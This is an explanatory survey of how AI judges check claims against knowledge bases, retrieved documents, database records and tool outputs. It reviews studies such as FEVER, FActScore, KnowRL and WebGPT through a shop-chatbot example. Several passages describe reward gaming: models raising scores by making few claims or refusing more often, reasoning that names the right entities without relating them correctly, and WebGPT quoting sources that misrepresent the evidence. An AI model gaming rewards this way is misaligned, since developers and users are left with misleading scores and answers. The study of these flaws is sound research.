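# What AI evaluators check claims against: knowledge bases, retrieved documents, database records and tool outputs

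## How AI feedback is checked against outside material

AI feedback is a score, preference or critique that one model produces about an answer. Developers use it to train or grade the model that wrote the answer, largely because a model can evaluate answers faster and more cheaply than human annotators can.

The model in training (the trained model) receives a prompt and writes an answer, often several. An evaluator, which is a second model or a program, scores each answer. Researchers call the evaluator a judge when it is a language model. A training algorithm then adjusts the trained model's internal numbers to make answers like the high scorers more likely. If the evaluator can't tell a true sentence from a false one, training will reinforce both. The usual remedy is grounding, which means the evaluator bases its verdict on outside material that someone can inspect, and not on its own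 memory.

Suppose an online shop that also sells over-the-counter medicines has a chatbot, and a customer asks it several questions at once. It replies that ibuprofen and paracetamol belong to different drug classes, that customers can return goods within 30 days, that the shop refunded order 4411 on 3 March, and that 120 euros plus 19% tax comes to 142.80 euros. A strong judge can probably check the drug classes from memory and do the sum. It cannot check the return period or the refund date without the shop's own files, and a wrong date such as 5 March would look just as plausible.

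### What a judge misses when it works from memory

AI judges can also get public facts wrong. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) point out that a judge may lack knowledge of recent events, rare names or specialised fields, and may give a confident wrong verdict even when it has the knowledge. They call these failures silent because nothing in the output marks the verdict as unreliable.

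A second model often has the same gaps as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. The researchers then used the answers of one model, the judge, as the key for marking the others. Wrong answers were marked correct when the judge had made the same mistake, and right answers were marked wrong when the judge had missed the question. As a result, weaker models looked better than they were and stronger ones looked worse.

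Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found something similar with judges that marked free-text answers without a reference answer. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The models in both experiments are now old, but both groups also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so newer judges may have the same problem. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that statistical correction is also limited. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

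In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) argue that both human and AI annotators may also judge a long answer by its style when they can't check its facts. In a programming test, they paired correct solutions to competition problems with wrong ones written by GPT-4. AI judges without tools chose the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers suspect that the judges favoured text resembling their own output.

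Stronger models are less swayed by surface cues, but they are still affected. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) scores judges on their susceptibility to twelve biases, including length, displays of authority and attractive formatting. GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 35.2 overall, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 10.2. o4-mini scores 12.3 overall but 30.5 on length.

Some errors cannot be detected from the answer alone, however good the judge is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system fetched three passages and replied that they did not settle the matter. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the error, because one of them listed a price range per square foot.

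Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured the effect more broadly with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Most of the numerical predictions the researchers derived from their theory failed, but this comparison doesn't depend on the theory. It suggests that buying a better judge improves accuracy much less than showing a cheap one the evidence.

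Acting on uninformed feedback can make answers worse. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a system revised its answers using reports from a judge without access to the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise without giving it a report raised the share to 87%.

How much outside material helps an AI judge depends on how the judge is already set up. Findeis and colleagues tested judges on pairs of long factual answers, one of which contained planted errors. Adding web search raised a plainly prompted judge's agreement with the correct choice from 63% to 81%. With a more elaborate prompt, the same underlying model reached 78% without search and 80% with it.

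### The steps of a grounded check

Most automatic methods for fact-checking long answers break each answer into small claims, then verify each claim against evidence, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes.

The evaluator first splits the reply into statements of a single fact each, rewritten so that they make sense alone. If the shop's chatbot writes "we refunded it on 3 March", the claim to check is "the shop refunded order 4411 on 3 March", because "it" doesn't identify the order. Splitting also makes the final score more sensitive to how wrong a reply is. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) added errors to correct answers in four stages. In an answer about American Independence Day, the first stage moves the Declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and by the last, Spain has replaced Britain as the colonies'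 ruler. A method that compared answers claim by claim with a correct reference tracked the growing errors better than judges that gave one overall mark.

Next the evaluator obtains evidence for each claim. It may look up an entry, search a collection of documents, query a database or run a program. Evaluators that call such tools became common from 2023. The evaluator needs the right evidence. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the true source, its unfounded complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Given only the most relevant 11% of the true source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it could find with all of it.

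Then comes a verdict on each claim, and there are three:

- **Supported**: the evidence backs the claim. The shop's policy page gives 30 days for returns.
- **Refuted**: the evidence contradicts it. The page gives 14 days.
- **Not enough information**: the evidence settles nothing. The page covers delivery and never mentions returns.

An AI judge can be given evidence and still rely on what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the correct reference answer with a wrong one and telling judges to mark strictly by the reference. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem looks much weaker in at least one newer model, but size alone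 did not eliminate it in the other model families tested.

Last, the evaluator combines the verdicts into a score. The simplest score is the share of claims that are supported. The chatbot gets 1 if all four of its claims pass, and 0.75 if only the refund date is wrong. Formulas for training rewards add other terms, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by making only one safe claim.

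### Silence and the two kinds of error

The simple fraction depends on the evaluator's silence rule, which is its rule for scoring a claim that the evidence does not settle. Suppose the evidence supports the drug classes and the tax sum, the refund record shows 5 March, and the search finds nothing about returns. Two claims are then supported, one is refuted and one is open. An evaluator that counts the open claim as wrong gives the reply 2/4, or 0.50. One that leaves it out of the count gives 2/3, or about 0.67. One that accepts any claim the evidence doesn't contradict gives 3/4, or 0.75.

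If the retrieved documents don't mention a policy, the policy may not exist, or the search may have failed to return the passage that describes it, which is called a retrieval miss. The evaluator usually can't tell which. It can also abstain, meaning it declines to decide the claim. The judge built by Badshah and colleagues does this as a last resort. It answers from memory when its measured uncertainty is low and searches the web when it isn't. If it is still too uncertain after the search, it flags the case for a person.

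An incomplete record can mislead an AI judge when it presents missing information as a definite answer. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to spot citations of internet standards that newer standards had replaced. They gave the judges a record of replacements with half its entries deleted, which listed the old document as "in force" wherever an entry was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations whose entries were missing when it had only the documents, but just one when it also had the incomplete record. The test was small and covered a single collection, but the other three judges also did worse with the record than without it.

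Whatever rule it uses, an evaluator can accept a wrong claim or answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Papers on error detection, including Kumar and colleagues', often count a flagged error as the "positive", which swaps the two terms. In training, a false positive reinforces a falsehood, while a false negative pushes the model away from something true.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge more often rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. Nearly all the disagreements were false negatives, which made up 10.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for false positives. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that the humans thought correct and accepted about 3% of those they thought wrong. Some of the rejected answers were consistent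 with the facts but less specific than the official answer.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports the same imbalance. When judges marked 624 answers against reference answers, they were too strict in 66 cases and too lenient in 5. Most of the strict errors came from incomplete references. For 26 answers that the reference-based labels had marked wrong but human annotators found factually correct, judges gave average scores of 0.291 to 0.339 with only the references and 0.645 to 0.780 with retrieved facts. A match with a reference is therefore fairly reliable, but a mismatch may only mean that the references omit a correct answer.

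### Four kinds of outside material

The chatbot's four claims each call for a different kind of source.

| Source | Who vouches for it | How the evaluator queries it | What comes back | How it changes | Claim it can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated knowledge base | Editors or experts who maintain it | Looks up an entry or searches the articles | A fact or an article | Editors revise it; evaluators often use a snapshot, a copy from one date | Ibuprofen and paracetamol belong to different drug classes |
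| Retrieved document | Whoever published the document | Sends a text query to a search system | The passages that the system ranks highest | The publisher edits it; the search index catches up later | Customers can return goods within 30 days |
| Database record | The organisation that keeps the database | Sends a structured query, such as "refund date for order 4411" | A row, or a value computed from rows | Staff and software write to it as events happen | The shop refunded order 4411 on 3 March |
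| Tool output | Whoever wrote the program, and whoever supplied the inputs | Runs the program on chosen inputs | A number, an error message or a test result | Each run computes it afresh; the program changes when someone edits it | 120 euros plus 19% tax is 142.80 euros |

"Verified" material can still be wrong, because the word means only that someone or something vouched for it. The policy page may date from before the shop changed its terms. A clerk may have entered the refund against the wrong order, in which case the query will return a refund that order 4411 never had. The calculator will give 142.80 euros even if the product qualifies for a lower tax rate, because it uses the 19% rate it was given.

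The four kinds of material also overlap. Wikipedia is a curated source, but evaluators often search it like any other collection of documents. They turn each passage into a vector (a list of numbers that roughly encodes its meaning) and fetch the passages whose vectors are closest to the claim's. Evaluators also reach databases through tools, since some program has to send the query. Sorting by technique would therefore put the same material in two places. It is more useful to sort by who is responsible for the material, which can be tested by asking who would have to fix a mistake. If Wikipedia has a drug in the wrong class, its editors must correct the article, however the evaluator found it. If the refund date is wrong, the shop must correct its records, since changing the query program won't fix the date.

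## Curated knowledge bases, from 2018

Fact-checking software used Wikipedia as a reference years before developers trained language models on the resulting verdicts. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) provided 185,445 short claims to check against Wikipedia, at a time when most fact-checking datasets held a few hundred. Each claim is labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and the first two labels come with the Wikipedia sentences that justify them.

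Annotators worked from a copy of Wikipedia made in June 2017. They took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages, wrote claims from them, and produced altered versions, for example by negating a claim or swapping one person for another. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the original sentence labeled each claim and marked the evidence. Some claims require evidence from more than one page. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a checker needs one article that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank.

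A system earns credit for a supported or refuted verdict only if it also returns the right sentences as evidence. The researchers' own best system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to return the right evidence. Part of the gap may come from the dataset. Expert annotators with no suggested time limit searched all of Wikipedia for usable evidence on a sample of claims, and the ordinary annotators had recorded only 72.36% of it. A system that found one of the missing sentences could lose credit. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes the competition that followed, reports a partial fix in which annotators assessed the new evidence that competing systems had found and the organisers used it to extend the test set.

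### From single claims to whole answers

People wrote FEVER's claims one at a time, whereas a language model writes paragraphs that mix true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found such a mixture inside 40% of ChatGPT's individual sentences. Their method asks a model for a person's biography and splits the reply into single-fact claims, which the researchers call atomic facts. For each fact, the evaluator retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia article and decides whether they support it. The score of an answer *y* is the share of its facts that pass:

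$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

*A<sub>y</sub>* is the list of atomic facts in the answer and *C* is the chosen source. The term after the summation sign equals 1 when the source supports fact *a* and 0 when it doesn't. The model's FActScore is the average of this formula's value over the prompts it answers.

Freelancers first labelled biographies of 183 people by hand. Where two of them labelled the same text, they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written it. By their labels, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The automated evaluator estimated such scores with an error below 2%. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in a model's overall score, so the evaluator could have misjudged more than 2% of individual facts. Those mistakes matter more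 when developers use the scores of single answers for training, as they soon did.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold fairly well there. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states the same three. The assumptions fit other subjects less well. In a medical answer, for example, a wrong dose would lower the score only as much as a wrong launch year for the drug.

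A model can raise its score by making fewer claims or by refusing to answer. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests, and its average score excluded them. If each refusal had counted as zero, its score would have been 50.0%.

### Facts stored as triples

Articles are prose that a person or program has to interpret. A knowledge graph instead stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (ibuprofen, belongs to class, non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug). Wikidata is a general knowledge graph that volunteers edit. In medicine, researchers often build graphs from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies.

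To check the shop chatbot's claim that ibuprofen and paracetamol belong to different drug classes, an evaluator first finds the entry for each drug. It then picks the relation that corresponds to "belong to", fetches each drug's classes and compares them. If the graph lists ibuprofen as an NSAID and paracetamol as an analgesic (a painkiller), the claim passes. The lookup can fail before the comparison. American sources call paracetamol acetaminophen, so an evaluator that lacks the alias may find no entry.

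A bare triple has no place for dates, conditions or degree. The statement "ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, mainly at high doses over long periods" becomes (ibuprofen, may cause, stomach bleeding). An answer that predicts bleeding after a single tablet would match the graph about as well as a careful one. Some graphs attach extra fields to a triple, which help only if the evaluator reads them. Wikidata, for example, can record when a head of government took office and left.

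### Training against a knowledge base

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a Wikipedia snapshot from November 2023 to train models that reason in writing before they answer. During training, the model writes several responses to each question. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning in each response into atomic facts and checks them against the most relevant Wikipedia text. The first reward is the share of facts that pass, from 0 to 1. The second is 1 if the response follows the required format and −1 if it doesn't. The third is 2 if the final answer is correct, −1 if it is wrong, and 1 if the model declines to answer. The training algorithm adds the three rewards and reinforces responses that score above the average for the same question.

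The researchers tested a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They also retrained it with parts of the reward removed or changed. The last column below shows what remains after subtracting wrong answers and refusals.

| Reward used in training | Wrong | Refused | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.0% | 20.3% | 1.7% |
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
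| Format and Wikipedia checks | 80.7% | 17.3% | 2.0% |
| Format and final answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 2.0% |
| All three (KnowRL) | 57.7% | 40.7% | 1.7% |
| All three, but refusals cost a point | 78.7% | 20.3% | 1.0% |

KnowRL cut wrong answers by 20 percentage points, but only because the model refused more often. It got five of the 300 questions right both before and after training. The gain disappears when training penalizes refusals by a point instead of rewarding them. Adding Wikipedia checks to the other two rewards cut wrong answers by three percentage points, or nine questions, which could easily be chance. On a Chinese counterpart of the test, the same addition raised wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%.

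KnowRL is weak evidence that checking claims against Wikipedia makes a model more truthful, though the checks may have helped in other ways. When the researchers added them to the format reward alone, accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 39.4% to 47.5%.

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, derived a reward from a medical graph based on UMLS. They used paths, which are chains of triples where each one starts at the entity on which the previous one ended. A language model turned the paths into multiple-choice questions, so every question came with the chain of facts behind its answer. During training, a program looks for the path's entities in the model's reasoning:

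$$R_{\text{path}} = \min(1.2 \times \text{coverage} + 0.3 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{at least 2 matches}],\ 1.5)$$

Coverage is the share of the path's entity terms that appear in the reasoning, and a penalty for repetition scales the result down. The model also gets 0.1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

Kansal and Jha trained a 14-billion-parameter model on paths of one to three triples and tested it on paths of two to five. It answered 83.62% of questions correctly, compared with 75.95% for a version trained only to imitate worked solutions. The gain was largest on the longest paths, at 11.1 points. Most of the improvement probably came from the reward for correct answers. On a smaller model, that reward alone raised accuracy from 70.86% to 79.54%, and adding the path reward raised it to 82.20%.

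The path reward depends on which entities the reasoning names, not on whether it relates them correctly. Suppose the path runs from ibuprofen to NSAIDs to stomach bleeding, and a model reasons that ibuprofen is not an NSAID and prevents stomach bleeding. Its reasoning names all three entities, so it gets the full 1.5. If its final answer is also wrong, its total is still 0.5. A correct answer whose reasoning names none of the entities gets only 0.1.

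Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, changed this by giving the path reward only when the final answer is correct. Their graph came from a single neuroscience textbook, and reinforcement learning raised accuracy 2.2 points above what imitation had achieved. The trained model still made mistakes about relations, such as describing a modulatory effect as an inhibitory one. Stephen and Jha attribute these mistakes to overlapping relation types in the graph and have not measured how often they occur, but the reward was also unlikely to correct them because it does not check relations.

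### When the entry is missing

Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to treat a statement that the source doesn't contain as unknown (an open-world reading) rather than false (a closed-world reading). For example, if the claim was that Shakira is Canadian and the only evidence was that she is a Colombian singer, annotators were to choose "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships.

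FActScore in effect uses the closed-world reading, since every fact either passes or fails. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had rejected. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia, but seven failed because the page lacked information. One of the seven was that an actor had donated to charities, which may well be true. Another was that the actress Julia Faye had a role in *Cleopatra* (1934), which neither her page nor the film's page mentions. The omission is stronger evidence of an error in Faye's case, because articles about films usually list the cast.

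Three more of the 30 were annotation errors. In one, the person's page didn't mention that he had worked for a newspaper, but the newspaper's page did. An evaluator that searches only the subject's article will repeat this mistake. KnowRL's checks are also pass or fail, so a true reasoning step lowers the reward if the retrieved text doesn't cover it.

A missing entry can cause the opposite error with the drug-class claim. Ibuprofen reduces inflammation and relieves pain, so a full record would list it as both an NSAID and an analgesic. If the graph lists ibuprofen only as an NSAID and paracetamol only as an analgesic, an evaluator will find no class in common. With the full record, both drugs are analgesics, and the verdict depends on which classification the chatbot meant. Accepting a claim that two things share no class therefore requires assuming that both lists are complete.

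That assumption is sometimes safe. A person has only one date of birth, so a different date on record refutes the claim if the record is correct. Properties such as drug class, citizenship and film role can have several values, so the evaluator needs some reason to believe the list is complete before it treats a missing value as a refutation.

### The wrong entry under the right name

Ambiguous names can lead an evaluator to the wrong entry. Thorne and colleagues give the example of a claim that David Beckham was with United. Their annotators knew that the claim came from Beckham's page, so they easily took "United" to mean Manchester United. A program without that hint has to choose among many things called United, including United Airlines.

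If an evaluator fetches the article of another person with the same name, it may reject a correct date of birth and accept an incorrect one. Its evidence will look sound because the article does contain the incorrect date. FActScore largely avoids this because the researchers choose the person first and know which article to use. An evaluator of ordinary chat answers has to work out from the text which person is meant.

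### Mistakes in the source

One of the 30 rejected facts in Min and colleagues' sample came from Wikipedia. PerplexityAI had written, in almost the same words as Wikipedia, that the film *Kick* brought its director various awards for a debut. But a table in Wikipedia listed only one award, and the researchers judged the table to be right. The claim in Wikipedia's prose cited a news article that didn't support it. An evaluator that retrieved only the prose would have accepted the error.

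Knowledge graphs have similar problems, especially when software builds them. Stephen and Jha had one language model extract relations from their textbook and two others check the relations. The checkers rejected 1,843 of 8,000, or 23%. The textbook's writers never saw the remaining 6,157 in that form, so they can't vouch for them.

### Snapshots and answer keys that age

Even a correct entry may become outdated. Researchers like snapshots because everyone can repeat an experiment against the same text, but that text stays fixed as facts change, while a live table can be updated. A model trained with KnowRL's 2023 snapshot could lose reward for correctly naming an official who took office in 2024.

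Answer keys go out of date in the same way. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular sets of factual questions. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers, and compared them with the keys as of 19 July 2025. One key still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. The researchers also tested eight models and counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the key had a different one. Both rates below are shares of the time-sensitive questions, not of the whole set.

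| Question set | Released | Outdated answers in the key | Current answers marked wrong, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37.05% | 9.16% to 19.92% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 63.78% | 7.56% to 17.11% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24.19% | 9.52% to 24.06% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 36.88% | 8.13% to 23.13% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28.26% | 10.51% to 22.46% |

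The true rates may be somewhat lower. In a manual check of 105 of the "current" answers, about one in ten didn't match the evidence from the search, and such mistakes can make a valid key look outdated. Age alone doesn't fully explain the differences between sets, since Natural Questions is one of the older sets but has the lowest rate.

BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, so Jiang and colleagues could test the effect of old evidence. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B matched the current answers 2.67 percentage points more often than it matched BoolQ's old answer key. With the passage, it matched the key 12.22 points more often than the current answers. The old text made the model more likely to give old answers, and a judge that reads an old snapshot could be biased in the same way.

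A wrong answer may be out of date, or the model may have made it up. FActScore gives both zero. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) used Wikidata's dates to tell them apart. They collected 1,342 facts about who governs, coaches, chairs or owns something. For each fact, they downloaded everyone recorded in that role, with the start and end of each tenure, as of 27 April 2026. A program looks up the model's answer in this timeline. Asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Tuchel. Luis Enrique has the job now, but Tuchel once held it, so the answer is outdated. For the football club NK Lokomotiva, Llama 2 named Bilić, who doesn't appear in the club's timeline, so the program classes the answer as invented.

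A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for the dated record. Across six models with training data that ended between September 2022 and June 2024, detectors based on uncertainty or apparent correctness scored 0.49 to 0.57 at spotting facts that had since changed, where 0.5 is guessing. A detector trained for this purpose on the models' internal activations scored 0.83 to 0.95, but outside evaluators often have no access to those activations. The timeline also has a weakness, because the label "invented" assumes that Wikidata is complete. If Wikidata omits a caretaker coach, an answer that correctly names him will be labelled "invented".

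### The circularity argument

Language models learn from Wikipedia and from the many websites that copy it. If the evaluator also checks a model's claims against Wikipedia, training can reward the model for repeating Wikipedia's errors. This happens when the model has learned an error and the evaluator retrieves the same error as evidence. In that case, a model that gives the correct version loses reward.

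The size of the effect depends on how many errors the model shares with the knowledge base. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 400 are wrong, and 10 of those repeat mistakes in Wikipedia. An otherwise perfect evaluator that checks against Wikipedia rejects 390 of the wrong claims and accepts 10. Training against its verdicts should make the model much more accurate overall. It will also make the 10 shared errors more frequent, and as the others disappear, the model's score will approach 100% while those errors remain. A judge that works from memory doesn't avoid the problem, since it was probably trained on Wikipedia too. Wikipedia has the advantage that anyone can look up an article and correct it.

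Published results give little indication of the real number. The sample of 30 facts contains one error from Wikipedia, but it includes only facts that annotators rejected. If the model made the same error as Wikipedia and nothing else in Wikipedia contradicted it, annotators would have accepted it, so it would not be in the sample. The film awards error was noticed only because Wikipedia was inconsistent.

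Kansal and Jha's experiment can't settle the matter either, because their training questions, rewards and test questions all come from the same graph. A model that has learned a wrong triple from the graph will be marked right when it is tested on that triple. This also complicates their finding that the trained model beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the longest paths, because a general model that disagreed with the graph for a good reason would be marked wrong.

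KnowRL does use outside tests, and its model gave five correct answers both before and after training, which suggests that the Wikipedia checks added few facts, true or false. But SimpleQA doesn't specifically target questions on which Wikipedia is wrong. A direct test would compare an old Wikipedia snapshot with a later one and collect the entries that editors corrected, excluding those they updated to reflect new events. Researchers could then train a model against the old snapshot and count how often it gives the uncorrected version before and after training. If the circularity argument is right, that count should rise even as the model's other errors fall.

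## Retrieved documents, from 2021

No single reference work covers every claim a model can make. For example, no encyclopaedia lists the returns rule in the shop chatbot's claim. From 2021, developers fetched evidence separately for each answer, usually through a commercial search engine. They showed this evidence to human raters at first, and later to AI judges instead.

### Quotes for human raters

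In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, click a link, scroll, find text on a page or quote a passage. The software saved each quoted passage with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved passages, and wrote its answer from them.

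Human raters then compared pairs of answers with the quotes attached. The researchers used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the answer that raters will prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted score. Raters preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser 56% of the time. A separate group, who saw the answers without citations, preferred WebGPT's to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

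Nakano and colleagues showed raters the quotes because judging whether a given source supports a claim is much easier than judging whether an arbitrary claim is true. Clear instructions for checking support are also easier to write, so raters agree more often. But the model picks the evidence for its own answer, and training rewards it for quotes that raters find convincing, even if those quotes misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The researchers give an example of an answer based on an unreliable source. When asked whether people succeed if they dream of something and make a wish, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

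In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind describe GopherCite, a system that sends a question to Google Search and gives a language model text from the results. GopherCite constrains the model's output so that every quote matches a document word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers kept only raters whose preferences matched their own on at least 85% of a test set.

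Raters found answers from the best versions of the system both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. The system could also decline to answer questions on which its reward model gave low scores. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the shares rose above 90% and 80%, respectively.

One of GopherCite's baselines shows how strongly the choice of evidence affects a verdict. Raters saw the same correct answers to the short questions, paired with different pieces of text from the relevant Wikipedia articles. They accepted 83.5% of the answers when the text was a paragraph that human annotators had picked, 51.3% when it was the sentence that a program had picked as the best match for the words in the question and answer, and 3.5% when it was a random sentence. An evaluator with a poor search will therefore reject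 many correct answers, even if it reads the evidence well.

A genuine quote can also support a false claim. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, GopherCite's answers rarely counted as true. Menick and colleagues explain that a document about a fictional world can support an answer as well as a factual document can. The reward model also received only the quote, so it could not detect if the next sentence in the document reversed the meaning.

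### Evaluators that run their own searches

By 2024, language models were both searching for evidence and judging claims against it. That year, Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which works like FActScore but searches Google instead of the subject's Wikipedia article. The trained model no longer picks the evidence, so it has less opportunity to cherry-pick, though it may still influence the search because the wording of its claims shapes the queries.

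A smaller collection can sometimes replace the web. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with a Wikipedia search instead of Google to save money. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. The lower correlation for unsupported claims is consistent with Wikipedia lacking evidence for some true claims. As with FActScore, two methods can produce similar totals while judging individual claims differently.

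*Confirmation bias* (2025) adapted SAFE to questions that don't ask for a list of facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke clinical and legal cases into smaller questions that a search engine could answer. SAFE checked the answers, and Claude combined the results into one verdict.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that FActScore and SAFE assume every claim is checkable. Ordinary answers also contain advice, opinions and hypothetical examples. An evaluator that looks for evidence that a beach is lovely will probably find none and mark the writer down. VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims. According to the definition quoted in *VeriFastScore* (2025), such a claim describes a single event or state, with any details of time or place needed to identify it. The evaluator sends each claim to a search engine, and a language model compares the claim with the results. Human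 raters found VeriScore's extracted claims more sensible than those of competing methods across eight kinds of writing task, but this does not show that its verdicts are correct.

VeriScore also addresses a weakness of FActScore, which a model can satisfy by making only a few safe claims. It calculates precision *P*, the share of claims that the evidence supports, and a rough measure of recall *R*, the number of supported claims divided by an expected number *K*, up to a maximum of 1. *K* is the median number of supported claims in all the models' answers to that type of question. The final score combines the two:

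$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose *K* is 18. An answer with 12 claims, 9 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.60. An answer with 3 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.17, so it scores 0.29. The formula assumes that a good answer contains about as many facts as other models' answers, so it would be unfair to a short reply to a simple question.

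The original VeriScore software took about two minutes to check one answer. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and model calls in parallel, which made VeriScore fast enough to use as a training reward. They kept the original version for their final tests. Researchers still use VeriScore with newer judges, such as GPT-5 in *Only Say What You Know* (2026). Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the judge and the web pages used may both differ.

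### How a search ranks passages

An evaluator usually can't rely on Google to rank a company's own documents. A common alternative is to combine search by meaning with search by matching words.

First, software cuts each document into passages, often of a few hundred words. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, and it does the same with the claim. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

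$$\cos(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\| \, \|p\|}$$

Here *q* is the claim's vector and *p* is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors' matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the claim "customers can return goods within 30 days" has the vector (3, 4) and the shop's current return page has (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

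The second search looks for words that the claim and the passage share. The standard formula, BM25, adds up the weights of these words. Rare words have higher weights, and each repetition of a word adds less. The formula also lowers the scores of long passages somewhat, because they contain more matching words by chance. In the table below, "return" has a weight of 1.5 and "30" has 1.2. "Customers" and "goods" have 0.8 each, "within" and "days" have 0.5 each, and "can" has 0.1. The example leaves out the adjustments for repetition and length.

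| Passage | Vector | Cosine (rank) | Keyword score (rank) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old return page: "Customers can return goods within 14 days" | (5, 12) | 0.97 (1) | 4.2 (1) | 0.0328 |
| Current return page: "Send purchases back for a refund up to 30 days after delivery" | (4, 3) | 0.96 (2) | 1.7 (3) | 0.0320 |
| Delivery page: "Customers can expect goods within 30 days" | (1, 0) | 0.60 (4) | 3.9 (2) | 0.0318 |
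| Label page: "Print a label for your return" | (12, 5) | 0.86 (3) | 1.5 (4) | 0.0315 |

Cosines and keyword scores use different scales, so adding them would make little sense, and reciprocal rank fusion uses only the ranks. A passage receives 1/(60 + rank) from each search, and the system adds the two values. The current return page gets 1/62 + 1/63, or 0.0320. The constant 60 is conventional, and it keeps a first place in one search from outweighing everything else.

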